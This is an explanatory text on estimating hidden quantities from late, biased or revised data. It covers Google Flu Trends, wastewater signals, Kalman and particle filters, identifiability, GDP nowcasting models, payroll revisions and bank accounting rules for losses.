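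Lecture notes from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln describe the first version of Google Flu Trends as "part flu detector, part winter detector". It completely missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which did not follow the usual flu season. Google updated the model that year, but its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. According to Lazer, a political scientist who studied the failure, its estimate of the peak in the winter of 2012/13 was 2.3 times the correct figure.

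Random errors would have fallen on both sides. These errors persisted, so one week's error helped to predict the next. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, showed that combining Google's estimates with the CDC's older figures, and recalibrating continually, gave substantially better results than either source alone. In a simple version of this correction, *x* is Google's estimate, *y* is the CDC's figure and the CDC's data are two weeks old:

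$$\hat y(t) = x(t) \times \frac{y(t-2)}{x(t-2)}.$$

Suppose Google's estimate was 8 per cent two weeks ago, when the CDC's figure was 4 per cent, and is 9 per cent now. Google's estimate was twice the CDC's figure, so the corrected estimate is half of 9 per cent, or 4.5 per cent. The official data set the level, and the searches add the change over the latest two weeks. The correction fails if the ratio of Google's estimate to the CDC's figure jumps within those two weeks, for instance because alarming news makes healthy people search for flu.

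### When the calibration drifts

Google could also change the ratio of flu searches to flu cases without meaning to. If it starts suggesting "flu symptoms" to people who type "fever", flu searches rise even if flu cases don't. Computing power has a similar weakness as an early signal of AI capability, since developers keep learning to do more with the same amount.

Immunity can change both how much virus people shed into wastewater and how far the wastewater signal runs ahead of cases and hospital admissions. *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine* reports that in Ottawa and Hamilton, Canada, the signal led Covid cases by 5–10 days before mass vaccination but had no lead afterwards. Its lead over hospital admissions fell from 10–14 days to 3–4. Its correlations with cases and admissions strengthened over the same period, so anyone who judged the signal by correlation alone would have thought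 it was improving.

A laboratory test can miss a new variant entirely. EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses* (2026) reports that American wastewater laboratories failed to detect a type of measles virus that caused about 5 to 10 per cent of US cases in 2025. Officials later released a modified procedure that detects it better. Sewage can also contain a virus that did not come from people. Burnor and colleagues ended their study on 16 March 2024 because some Californian samples later that month contained high concentrations of H5 bird flu, probably from contaminated dairy products.

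Recalibrating wastewater data against official case counts works only if those counts include a constant share of infections. If half the people who used test centres switch to home tests, recorded cases fall by half while the amount of virus in sewage stays the same. An analyst who recalibrates to the new counts will conclude that each infection now sheds twice as much virus, and will underestimate infections from then on. A random-sample survey is a better reference, but it has to keep running for as long as the wastewater programme relies on it.

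## The state-space model that these methods share

The correction to Google Flu Trends started from an old official figure and added the change in searches since then. A state-space model does the same thing more generally, using one equation for how the hidden state changes and another for how it produces the data:

$$x_t = F x_{t-1} + w_t \qquad\qquad y_t = H x_t + v_t$$

Here x is the hidden state in week *t* and y is the data. *F* and *H* are numbers, or tables of numbers if there are several states or indicators. The noise w, with variance *Q*, represents real but unpredictable changes, and v, with variance *R*, represents errors in the data. This *R* is not the reproduction number. Economic statisticians use the same pair of equations in dynamic factor models.

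### Delay, under-reporting and noise

Delay and under-reporting both belong in the observation equation. If officials eventually hear about a share *a* of infections, and a fraction f(d) of those reports arrives after *d* weeks, then

$$y_t = a \sum_d f(d)\,I(t-d) + v_t.$$

This is the convolution from back-calculation with noise added. Each count depends on infections from several weeks, so the hidden state has to include the infections from all of those weeks.

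Another way is to add waiting compartments to the state, as *Inference on spatiotemporal dynamics for networks of biological populations* (2023) does. Each newly infectious person whose case will be reported also enters a first waiting compartment, moves to a second after a random time, and becomes a reported case on leaving the second. These compartments do not affect transmission, but they let next week's state depend only on this week's, which many filters require.

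Under-reporting lowers the count and also adds noise, because the infections that officials hear about are partly a matter of chance. *Inference in Gaussian state-space models with mixed effects for multiple epidemic dynamics* (2021) therefore includes the reporting rate in both *H* and the variance of the noise. With 1,000 infections and a reporting rate of 25 per cent, the expected count is 250, with a standard deviation of about 14 from chance alone.

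The methods in the earlier sections fill in different parts of these equations. The reporting triangle provides the reporting delays. Deconvolution takes those delays as known and solves for infections, and its smoothness penalty has the same effect as a small *Q*.

### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter estimates the state one week at a time. In this example, the state x is the natural logarithm of weekly infections, and the counts have already been corrected for delay and under-reporting. The simplest model has no trend, so infections stay level except for random changes. With Q = 0.01, infections typically change by about 10 per cent in a week. With R = 0.12, a count is typically wrong by about a third.

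Last week's estimate was 1,000 infections, with a variance of P = 0.03 on the log scale. The filter first predicts. Without a trend, the prediction for this week is also 1,000, but its variance is larger because infections may have changed since:

$$M = P + Q = 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04.$$

It then compares the prediction with the new count, which is 1,500. The gap on the log scale is ln(1,500/1,000) = 0.405. Next it corrects the prediction by a fraction of the gap, called the gain:

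$$K = \frac{M}{M+R} = \frac{0.04}{0.16} = 0.25.$$

A quarter of 0.405 is 0.101, which raises the estimate to 1,107. The filter then updates the variance to (1 − K)M = 0.03, the same value it started with, so the gain will be 0.25 again next week. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 790 to 1,550, a factor of 1.40 either way.

The gain is large when the prediction is uncertain and small when the data are noisy. Once the gain has settled, it depends only on the ratio *Q*/*R*, here 1/12. If no count arrives one week, the filter predicts without correcting, and the variance grows by *Q*.

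The variance formulas do not contain the data, so the filter gives the same margin of error whether its predictions have been good or bad.

### The standing lag of a filter without a trend

Suppose infections start to grow by r = 0.2 a week on the log scale, or about 22 per cent. The filter still predicts no change, so each prediction is too low by last week's error plus 0.2. The correction removes a quarter of that gap. The error *e* stops growing when

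$$e = (1-K)(e + r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{r(1-K)}{K} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.75}{0.25} = 0.6.$$

Because e^0.6 is 1.8, the true number of infections ends up 1.8 times the estimate. The table assumes that every count is exactly right.

| Weeks of growth | True infections | Filter's estimate | True value divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1,492 | 1,147 | 1.3 |
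| 4 | 2,226 | 1,477 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4,953 | 2,887 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 11,023 | 6,166 | 1.8 |

An error of 0.6 equals three weeks of growth at a rate of 0.2 a week, so the filter has added a three-week delay to data that had none. Its published interval, a factor of 1.40, does not contain the true value. The problem is still detectable, because the counts now exceed the predictions by 0.8 on average, whereas in a correct model the gaps would average zero.

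Analysts could raise the gain to 0.5, which would cut the lag to one week but let half of every counting error into the estimate. Or they can make the growth rate *g* a second hidden state:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + g_{t-1} + w_t \qquad\qquad g_t = g_{t-1} + u_t$$

If counts keep exceeding the predictions, the filter keeps raising its estimate of *g* until they no longer do. The persistent error disappears under steady growth.

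Allowing the growth rate to vary makes the estimate noisier. If the growth rate typically changes by about 0.07 a week, the gain for the level of infections rises to about 0.5 and the variance of the estimate doubles to 0.06. The count of 1,500 would now raise the estimate from 1,000 to about 1,220, even if the count was a clerical error, and would also raise the growth rate used for next week's prediction. When growth stops suddenly, this filter keeps projecting growth and overstates infections by up to 15 per cent for a few weeks.

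The trade is often worth making. In nfidd's course, replacing a random walk in case numbers with one in the reproduction number made the nowcast more accurate for the days nearest the present, at least on the course's simulated outbreak.

### Discrete and non-linear states

Some hidden states are categories, such as whether a region is quiet or in an outbreak. A hidden Markov model assigns a probability to each category and uses a table of the chances of moving between them. Suppose a quiet region has a 10 per cent chance of entering an outbreak each week, and an outbreak has an 80 per cent chance of continuing. Suppose also that high counts occur in 20 per cent of quiet weeks and 70 per cent of outbreak weeks.

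If the probability of an outbreak was 10 per cent last week, the prediction for this week is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17 per cent. A high count then raises it to

$$\frac{0.17 \times 0.7}{0.17 \times 0.7 + 0.83 \times 0.2} = 42\%.$$

A second high count the following week raises it to 69 per cent. These steps are the same as in the Kalman filter, except that they update a table of probabilities instead of an average and a variance.

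Epidemics are also non-linear, because new infections depend on the number of infectious people multiplied by the number who can still catch the disease. The extended Kalman filter approximates this curved relationship with a straight line near the current estimate. *Estimating Unobservable States in Stochastic Epidemic Models with Partial Information* (Ouabo Kamkumo, Mbouandi Njiasse and Wunderlich, 2025) uses the filter to estimate undetected Covid infections. In simulations, the filter's estimates were poor at first but soon tracked the true number closely. However, the researchers supplied the model's rates, for which German data was the most important source, so the simulations show how well the filter works when its equations are right.

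A particle filter does not assume linear relationships. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (Steyn, Parag and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version that starts with thousands of guesses at the hidden state, called particles. The program moves each particle forward at random according to the state equation and weights it by how well it explains the new data. It then draws a new set, in which particles with large weights appear more often. Researchers only need to be able to simulate the epidemic, however complicated the model is. However, the method takes more computing time, and after many rounds most particles descend from the same few early ones, so estimates for early dates become poor. Steyn and colleagues limit this problem by redrawing only the recent part of each particle's history.

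Particles can also represent two competing explanations at once. For New Zealand's first Covid wave, Steyn and colleagues found that the reproduction number had peaked either at about 7.3 on 17 March 2020 or at about 5.8 on 22 March. A Kalman filter describes its uncertainty with a single bell curve and would have blended the two. (The dates come from case reports, and Steyn and colleagues caution that reporting delays affect them.)

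### Filtering and smoothing

Filtering estimates the present state from the data so far, while smoothing estimates a past state using later data as well. In the example of the region, filtering gave a 42 per cent probability of an outbreak in the week of the first high count. After the second high count, smoothing raised the probability that the outbreak had already begun that week to 63 per cent.

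For the trend-free Kalman filter, the margins of error are as follows.

| Week being estimated | 95% margin, as a factor either way |
|---|---|
| Next week | 1.48 |
| This week | 1.40 |
| Last week | 1.36 |
| Two weeks ago | 1.33 |
| Many weeks ago | 1.29 |

The present is always the least certain point in the series up to today, because every earlier week has data on both sides of it. Delays make the difference larger. If counts arrive two weeks late, the estimate for today is a two-week forecast, and the margin grows to 1.55.

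Smoothing also removes the standing lag. In the middle of a long period of steady growth, the earlier data pull the trend-free estimate down and the later data pull it up, and in this model the two errors cancel exactly. Smoothed estimates for a finished epidemic would therefore follow the true curve, even though the model's real-time estimates had understated infections by a factor of 1.8. Tests of a nowcast have to use filtered estimates for this reason.

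### What no amount of data can determine

A hidden state is observable if the data would determine it once the model's parameters are known, and a parameter is identifiable if the data would determine its value. *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model* (Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen, 2026) defines structural identifiability for perfect data, which are continuous and free of noise. If two sets of parameters would produce the same perfect data, we cannot distinguish them by collecting more data.

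Infections and the reporting rate have this problem. The expected count is *a* × *I*, so 1,000 infections with 20 per cent reported give the same expected count as 500 with 40 per cent reported. Mielke and Christiansen (2023), in *Fundamental Lack of Information in Observed Disease and Hospitalization Data*, proved that the shape of the epidemic need not distinguish such cases, even though a larger epidemic should run out of people to infect sooner. Here is a numerical version of their argument.

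| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| People who can still catch the disease | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Infectious people | 1,000 | 500 |
| Daily chance of transmission per pair | 0.000002 | 0.000004 |
| New infections a day | 200 | 100 |
| Share of infections reported | 50% | 100% |
| Reported cases a day | 100 | 100 |
| Share of infected people who need hospital | 1% | 2% |

The case curves of both towns rise, peak and fall together because each town loses the same proportion of its susceptible people every day. Hospital admissions match too, so no one could tell from these data whether the disease had infected twice as many people or was twice as likely to put them in hospital.

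The argument holds only if we don't know how many people were susceptible at the start. It also fails once reinfections become common, because recovered people then affect the case curve, but early in an outbreak reinfections are too rare to help.

Some quantities remain identifiable even when infections are not. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen show that the effective reproduction number can be recovered even when the reporting rate is unknown, as long as it is constant. The incubation and infectious periods are harder to identify, because swapping the two can leave the data unchanged. When they started a standard fitting program from a million guesses, about 80 per cent led to the swapped values. In that example, the swapped values implied that the number of susceptible people was 2.1 times the whole population, so an upper limit on that number would have excluded them.

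Researchers can check for such problems before they collect any data. *Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Massonis, Banga and Villaverde, 2020) checks 36 model structures in 255 versions, which differ in what officials can observe and which parameters can change over time.

Slater and Bebeziqi (2025) give a counterexample in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, showing that the reporting rate can be estimated from case counts alone under strict assumptions about noise. If infections vary according to a Poisson distribution and officials miss each one independently, the missing cases weaken the correlation between one week's count and the next. The mean, the variance and this correlation then give three equations for three unknowns, one of which is the reporting rate. But more flexible noise, combined with a longer memory in the model,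 can make the rate impossible to recover. The estimate depends on the exact form of the noise, which epidemiologists usually know less well than the reporting rate.

Slater and Bebeziqi also found that dividing the counts by a known reporting rate does not correct the error from under-reporting. In their model, an analyst who ignored under-reporting would estimate a reproduction number of about 0.52 when the true value was 0.8 and 40 per cent of cases were reported. Division changes every count by the same factor, so it does not restore the correlation that under-reporting weakened. A constant reporting rate cancels out when an epidemic has a strong trend, but in this model the reproduction number is estimated from random fluctuations around a stable level.

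### What an outside anchor adds

A random-sample survey adds a second observation equation because its measure of infections does not depend on the reporting rate. If a survey finds 5,000 infections in a week when officials expect to have recorded 1,000 of that week's cases, the estimated reporting rate is 20 per cent. The margin of error of this estimate is roughly that of the survey.

Irons and Raftery (2021), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Infections from Deaths, Confirmed Cases, Tests, and Random Surveys*, used surveys from Indiana and Ohio in this way. They estimated that 272,000 people in Indiana had caught Covid by 1 May 2020, or 14.6 for every confirmed case. By 6 January 2021, the ratio of cumulative infections to confirmed cases had fallen to 2.6 because testing had expanded. Multiplying the January case count by 14.6 would have overstated total infections more than fivefold.

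For states without surveys, Irons and Raftery assumed that the share of infections detected grew with the square root of the number of tests per person, as it had in Indiana and Ohio. This assumption can be checked in Connecticut, where their model estimated that 7.9 per cent of people had recovered from the virus by early July 2020, while a random antibody survey that summer found 4.0 per cent. Only 7.8 per cent of the people invited took part in the survey, so it is hard to say which figure was wrong.

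An ongoing survey can track the reporting rate continuously. *Unifying incidence and prevalence under a time-varying general branching process* (2021) fitted a model to the ONS infection survey and found about 2.5 infections for each reported case. The ratio stayed fairly stable over the period studied, when PCR tests were easy to get.

### Where banks fit the model loosely

A supervisor could write the same equations for a bank. The hidden state would be the true value of its capital, which changes with interest rates and defaults, and the indicator would be the capital recorded in its accounts. For the thrifts, the observation equation would have a delay of years.

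But the standard filter assumes that errors in the data do not depend on the hidden state. A bank prepares its own accounts, and its managers have the strongest reason to overstate its capital when the bank is weak. Suppose a bank reports its capital accurately while it is above $3 million, and reports $3 million whenever it is lower. A report of $3 million could then mean true capital of $3 million or of minus $6 million, and a hundred such reports contain no more information than one. The state is unobservable below $3 million, where a supervisor most needs to know it. Supervisors need outside evidence here too, such as their own inspection of the loans.

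Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they rely on self-reports. Memon and colleagues cite a national study in Kenya in which 12 per cent of people said they did not wear masks, while direct observation found that nearly 90 per cent did not. A larger survey would have had a smaller margin of error but the same bias.

A filter estimates today's state from the data so far, whereas a stress test takes today's state as given and runs the state equation forward under a chosen scenario, such as a deep recession. If a bank reports $6 million in capital and the scenario costs it $4 million, it finishes with $2 million. If its true capital was $1 million, it would finish $3 million short, but the calculation would still give $2 million. Later data will eventually show whether a nowcast was right, but nobody can compare the projected losses with real ones unless the recession happens.

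## Estimating the current economy from late and revised data

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a period. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first, or advance, estimate about four weeks after each quarter ends. At that point BEA lacks some figures for the quarter's last month, including inventories, so it fills the gaps with assumptions. It publishes two more estimates at monthly intervals. Later revisions add data from larger surveys, tax records and, about every five years, a census of businesses, so a quarter's figure can change for years.

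BEA adjusts GDP growth for inflation and reports it at an annual rate, which is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year. A fall of 1 per cent in one quarter therefore appears as about −4 per cent, and an error of 0.25 per cent in the level of GDP moves the published growth rate by one percentage point.

### A few factors behind many series

Hundreds of monthly series contain some information about GDP, but GDP itself provides only four observations a year. A regression with 200 series and 80 quarters would fit the past perfectly and forecast badly. A dynamic factor model instead assumes that the series move together because a few hidden factors drive them all. With one factor, series *i* in month *t* is

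$$y_{i,t} = \mu_i + \lambda_i f_t + e_{i,t}.$$

Here μ is the series' average, f is the factor, λ measures how strongly the series responds to f, and e is the part specific to that series. A second equation describes how f changes from month to month, which makes this a state-space model.

In *Nowcasting* (2007), Giannone, Reichlin and Small applied the method, with two factors, to about 200 American series. The series end on different dates, which gives the newest rows of the table what the paper calls a "jagged edge". Late in March, for example, a business survey may already cover March while industrial production data stop at February. Giannone and colleagues estimated the λs from the part of the table where no series had a gap. They then ran a Kalman filter over the whole table, treating each missing value as an observation with infinite error, so that it received no weight.

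GDP is quarterly, so the model also has to convert months into quarters. O'Keeffe and Petrova (2025), in *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model*, give the usual approximation for first-quarter growth, before annualising:

$$g_{Q1} \approx \tfrac{1}{3}g_{Nov} + \tfrac{2}{3}g_{Dec} + g_{Jan} + \tfrac{2}{3}g_{Feb} + \tfrac{1}{3}g_{Mar}.$$

If output rises by 1 per cent in January and stays there, the quarterly average also rises by 1 per cent, because all three months are higher. If the rise comes in March instead, only one month is higher and the average rises by a third of a per cent. Once January's figures arrive, the growth rates for November, December and January are known, and together they carry two thirds of the total weight in first-quarter growth.

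### The news in each release

A strong report can lower a nowcast if the model had predicted a stronger one. Only the surprise matters, and forecasters call it the news. In the one-factor model, a release changes the estimate of GDP growth by

$$\beta \times \frac{\lambda M}{\lambda^2 M + R} \times (y - \hat y),$$

where ŷ is the predicted value, M is the variance of the factor before the release, R is the variance of the series' own noise, and β is the effect of the factor on GDP growth. Everything before the final bracket is the weight.

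Suppose β = 2, λ = 1 and both variances are 0.5. The survey's weight is then 1, so a reading 0.6 below its prediction lowers the nowcast by 0.6 points. The survey also halves the variance of the factor, to 0.25. If an equally noisy series for the same month arrives a week later, its weight is 0.67, because part of its information is already in the estimate.

The order of releases affects how useful each one is. Giannone and colleagues found that the Philadelphia Fed's business survey improved the nowcast most, because it was the first to cover the current month. Industrial production measures output more directly, but it comes out later and added nothing to the nowcast. In their test on 1995–2004, their model did worse than a forecast of constant growth until the employment report came out in the second month of the quarter.

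*The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes the bank's current model, which uses 35 data series. One factor affects all the series, three affect only surveys, labour data and prices respectively, and a fifth is active only from March to September 2020. The bank suspended the previous version in September 2021 because the pandemic data were too erratic. The new version lets the size of the noise change over time and allows for occasional outliers.

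Even with these changes, a reconstruction of the second quarter of 2020 put growth at −143.1 per cent when the April employment figures arrived, which is impossible because an economy cannot shrink by more than 100 per cent. The last estimate before the official release was −36.4 per cent, compared with an advance figure of −32.9 per cent. By the end of the quarter, the model's 68 per cent interval was only 2.8 percentage points wide.

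### Building GDP from its components

The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model estimates 13 components of GDP separately and adds them up in much the same way as BEA. It also has a factor, but according to the Atlanta Fed's *What Is GDPNow?*, the factor only fills in monthly data that have not come out yet.

A "bridge equation" then connects the monthly data to a component. Patrick Higgins, who created the model, gives one for business structures other than mines and wells in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times* (2025):

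$$\text{growth in the component} = 0.95 + 0.97 \times \text{growth in construction spending}.$$

Both growth rates are annualised, and spending is adjusted for price changes. If spending falls by 10 per cent, the equation gives a fall of 8.75 per cent. All business structures make up 2.9 per cent of GDP, so even an 8.75 per cent fall across the whole category would subtract only about a quarter of a percentage point from GDP growth.

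Inventories are much harder to estimate. GDP includes the change in businesses' stocks, which is close to zero on average but swings widely. From 2000 to 2019, its contribution to quarterly growth varied more than that of consumer spending, even though consumer spending is over two thirds of the economy.

### Errors by time before release

Almuzara and colleagues tested the New York Fed model on the data available each week. The table shows the model's typical error in percentage points, which is the square root of their mean squared error against the advance estimate.

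| Time before the advance estimate | 2006–2019 | Late 2020 to early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Four weeks | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| One day | 1.1 | 2.8 |

Two months of extra data removed about a quarter of the error before the pandemic, but almost none in the ten quarters after it. Since the researchers designed the model in 2023, knowing what had happened, its estimates would probably have been less accurate in real time.

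The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* reports a comparable error of 1.17 points for the model's last estimate before each GDP release from 2011 to mid-2025. The average miss, ignoring sign, was 0.77 points. The Atlanta Fed's *Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during Pandemic* (2022) puts the average miss at about 0.5 points before the pandemic and 1.9 from its start until May 2022. Economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal did about as well, with average misses of 0.5 and 1.7 points.

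O'Keeffe and Petrova built a hybrid model that applies common factors to six components of GDP. Its errors were about 15 per cent smaller than those of the New York Fed's model. It was also more accurate than GDPNow until about six weeks before the GDP release, when GDPNow overtook it. This makes sense because GDPNow adds up GDP's components, which works best when most of them are already known.

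### Gold imports in early 2025

BEA subtracts imports when it calculates GDP because consumption, investment and inventories include goods made abroad. Gold bars in a vault aren't counted in any of those categories, so BEA excludes them from the imports it subtracts. GDPNow did subtract them, and its nowcast for the first quarter of 2025 fell sharply after imports of gold bars rose from $2.1 billion in November 2024 to $28.7 billion in January 2025.

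Higgins (2025), in *The Switch*, calculated how large the distortion could become. If gold imports had stayed at their January and February average, they would have been $22.2 billion a month above the previous quarter, or $266 billion at an annual rate. That is about 0.9 per cent of GDP, and annualising the growth rate multiplies it by four, to 3.6 percentage points. The actual distortion was a little over half as large, partly because the model forecast lower gold imports for March. The surge was also hard to find because the main monthly trade report classified the bars as "finished metal shapes", and its figure for gold barely changed.

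The Atlanta Fed does not change GDPNow's code in the middle of a quarter, so from March it published a version adjusted for gold imports and exports beside the standard one. On 24 April the adjusted version estimated growth at −0.4 per cent and the standard version at −2.5 per cent (investingLive, *Atlanta GDPNow growth estimate adjusted for exports and imports of gold -0.4%*, 2025). The final estimates were −1.5 per cent for the adjusted version and −2.7 per cent for the standard one. BEA's advance estimate was −0.3 per cent, so the standard model's error was its largest since 2020.

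Gold explains only about half of that error. Companies were also importing ordinary goods ahead of new tariffs, and many of these went into inventories that the available data did not yet show. The hybrid model excluded gold and still gave −3.2 per cent on 18 April, when the New York Fed's model gave 2.6. The official figure was halfway between them. In the hybrid model, the import surge directly reduced the GDP estimate, whereas in the New York model it was one of 35 series and could affect the estimate only through the common factors.

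### Data vintages

A fair test of a nowcast needs the data as they stood at the time, before later revisions. In 2001 Dean Croushore and Tom Stark published a dataset of these vintages going back to 1965. Each column contains the whole history as it looked on one date, and each row contains the successive estimates for one quarter. The layout resembles the reporting triangle, except that revisions can raise or lower a figure. Giannone and colleagues had only the March 2005 vintage for most series, so they could reproduce which figures were missing on each date but not the original values of the published ones.

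Revisions can also change a verdict on past policy. The Taylor rule, a simple formula for a central bank's interest rate, is

$$i = 2 + \pi + 0.5(\pi - 2) + 0.5\,g,$$

where π is inflation and g is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. The gap is itself a hidden state. If inflation is 3 per cent and the gap appears to be −3, the rule recommends a rate of 4 per cent. If later data put the gap at zero, it recommends 5.5, and a historian using those data would conclude that a central bank that had followed the rule exactly had set rates far too low.

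In 2001, Athanasios Orphanides tested interest-rate rules using the figures that Federal Reserve staff had from 1987 to 1992. The rules' recommendations differed considerably from those based on revised data. Rules fitted to the revised data also gave a misleading account of how the Fed had behaved.

### The fourth quarter of 2008

The worst quarter of the financial crisis first appeared as a fall of 3.8 per cent at an annual rate.

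| Date of estimate | Growth in the fourth quarter of 2008 (per cent, annual rate) |
|---|---|
| January 2009 | −3.8 |
| February 2009 | −6.2 |
| March 2009 | −6.3 |
| July 2009 | −5.4 |
| July 2010 | −6.8 |
| July 2011 | −8.9 |

Later revisions have kept the annualised fall above 8 per cent. The first estimate implied that output fell by about 1 per cent in the quarter, and the 2011 figure implied a fall of 2.3 per cent. President Obama signed the main stimulus act on 17 February 2009, ten days before the first revision.

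The February revision came mainly from inventories, exports and consumer spending. BEA had to make assumptions about the missing December data, and recent experience is unreliable for this when spending is collapsing. Such errors tend to be largest at turning points, just as a filter without a trend lags when growth changes. But the July 2009 estimate showed a smaller fall than the March estimate, so extending the early revisions would not have given the final figure.

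### Payroll benchmarks and the 2025 shutdown

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates American employment each month from a survey of about 120,000 businesses and government agencies. Once a year it corrects this estimate using unemployment insurance tax records, which nearly all employers have to file. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary correction that would lower its estimate for March 2025 by 911,000 jobs. The final correction, in February 2026, was 898,000.

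The correction was about 0.6 per cent of all jobs, a small error for a survey. But people mostly use the survey to see how many jobs the economy is adding. Together with other changes made in February, the correction cut estimated job growth for all of 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000.

BLS gave two main causes in September. Some businesses had reported fewer jobs in their tax filings than in the survey, and businesses that did not answer the survey had weaker employment than those that did. The second cause is the same bias that arises when infected people are less likely to return a swab. Many outside economists also blamed the allowance BLS makes for firms too new to be in its sample. The allowance relied heavily on past patterns, so it could be too high when fewer firms were opening. BLS has since made it respond to current survey results.

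A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 stopped most of this work. BEA published its first estimate for the third quarter on 23 December, twelve weeks after the quarter ended. Other data are permanently missing. BLS could collect October's payroll figures afterwards because employers keep records, but it could not interview households retrospectively, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025. BLS also published no consumer price index for that month.

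BLS in effect carried September's rent level forward, which assumes that rents did not rise in October and lowers measured inflation until later data correct it. A factor model would have predicted the missing figure instead.

### Which revisions can be predicted

Some revisions add information that did not exist when the agency made its estimate. If p is the first figure and y the final one, then

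$$y = p + \nu,$$

where ν is unrelated to p. The first figure already used everything known, so nobody can improve on it. Other revisions remove an error that was in the first figure:

$$p = y + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is unrelated to y. An unusually high first figure is then likely to contain a positive error, and the best estimate of y lies closer to the average:

$$\hat y = \bar y + \frac{\sigma_y^2}{\sigma_y^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(p - \bar y).$$

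Suppose growth averages 2 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the first figure contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best estimate of the final figure is then 4/5 of the way from the average to the first figure, so a first figure of 6 per cent implies a final one of about 5.2 per cent. If the revision only added new information, the best estimate would still be 6 per cent.

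Economists distinguish revisions that add new information from those that correct avoidable errors by checking whether the first figures predict the revisions. Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro did this for American output in 1986 and concluded that the revisions mostly added information. More recent evidence suggests that the first figures also contain some avoidable error. O'Keeffe and Petrova compared forecasts from 2006 to 2024 with the GDP figures as they stood in April 2025, leaving out three extreme quarters. Forecasts from the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters just before each release were closer to those figures than BEA's advance estimates were.

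The payroll correction was also partly predictable. The tax records come out quarterly, before BLS announces the benchmark, and the previous year's benchmark had lowered the employment estimate by about 600,000, so analysts expected another large downward revision.

Revisions can stop being predictable when the agency changes how it makes its estimates. GDPNow uses revisions in the Census Bureau's inventory data to anticipate BEA's next revision, and for years the two sets of figures almost coincided. In March 2025, drug imports surged but the Census figures showed little increase in wholesalers' stocks, so BEA added an adjustment based on its own judgment, which GDPNow could not account for. In June the model put inventory growth for the first quarter at $97 billion, while BEA's figure was $160 billion. A higher first-quarter figure lowers measured growth in the second quarter, and Higgins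 calculates that this revision took 1.08 percentage points off the second-quarter nowcast.

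## How accounting rules decide when a bank's loss appears

Accounting rules let the thrifts keep their mortgages on the books at historical cost, so better data would not have corrected their accounts in the way they correct GDP estimates. Today's rules still allow similar treatment for most loans and many bonds.

### Three ways to value one bond

Under historical cost, a bank keeps an asset in its accounts at the price it paid. Under amortised cost, a bank that pays 95 for a bond that will repay 100 in ten years raises the book value from 95 to 100 in small steps over those years. Under both methods, the bank ignores changes in the market price. Under mark-to-market, or fair value, accounting, it records the asset at its current market price, or at an estimate if nobody is trading it.

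Suppose a bank pays 100 for a ten-year bond with a coupon of 1.5 per cent, and market rates then rise to 4.5 per cent. The bond is now worth

$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{1.5}{1.045^k} + \frac{100}{1.045^{10}} = 11.9 + 64.4 = 76.3.$$

If the bank has assets of 100, including 40 of such bonds, and capital of 10, its loss of 9.5 on the bonds leaves about 0.5 of capital at market prices. The figures in this example ignore tax. The capital the bank reports depends on how it has classified the bonds, and American rules offer three categories.

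| Classification | Where the loss of 9.5 goes | Capital in the accounts | Capital that regulators count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held to maturity | Only into the notes | 10 | 10 |
| Available for sale | Into equity, but not into profit | 0.5 | 10 at most banks, 0.5 at the largest |
| Trading | Into profit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A bank may classify a bond as held to maturity only if it intends to keep it until then and is able to.

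A bank that holds the bond to maturity still bears the loss, because it earns 3 a year less than it would on a new bond. Ten years of that shortfall, discounted at 4.5 per cent, are worth 23.7, which is exactly the fall in price. The argument for ignoring the price is that the bond will still repay 100, and if rates stay at 4.5 per cent, the price will rise to 78 after a year, 87 after five years and 100 at the end. Amortised cost spreads the loss over the ten years, as historical cost did for the thrifts, while mark-to-market shows all of it on the day rates rise.

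### When borrowers may not repay

Banks hold most loans at amortised cost and subtract an allowance for borrowers who will not repay. Under the older incurred-loss rule, they could generally add to this allowance only when there was evidence that a loss had already occurred. After the 2008 crisis, standard setters decided that this rule had delayed additions to the allowance too long and replaced it with expected-loss rules. The international standard, IFRS 9, took effect in 2018. The American standard, current expected credit losses (CECL), applied to most large listed banks from 2020 and to the rest from 2023.

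Suppose a bank lends $1,000 million for five years. It expects 1 per cent of the loans to default each year and expects to lose half the money on each default, so its expected losses are $5 million over the next year and $25 million over five. Soon afterwards economists forecast a recession, and the bank raises its expected default rate to 4 per cent a year. Its expected losses rise to $20 million over the next year and $100 million over five, though every borrower is still paying. The table gives the total loss recorded by each date, without discounting.

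| $ million | Incurred loss | IFRS 9 | CECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank makes the loans | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Economists forecast a recession | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The first 4 per cent of loans default | 20 | 100 | 100 |

Under CECL, the bank records a loan's expected lifetime losses from the first day. Under IFRS 9, it first records the losses expected from defaults in the next 12 months, then switches to lifetime losses once the risk of default has risen significantly. If managers decide that the recession forecast does not significantly raise that risk, the bank records $20 million in the second row instead of $100 million.

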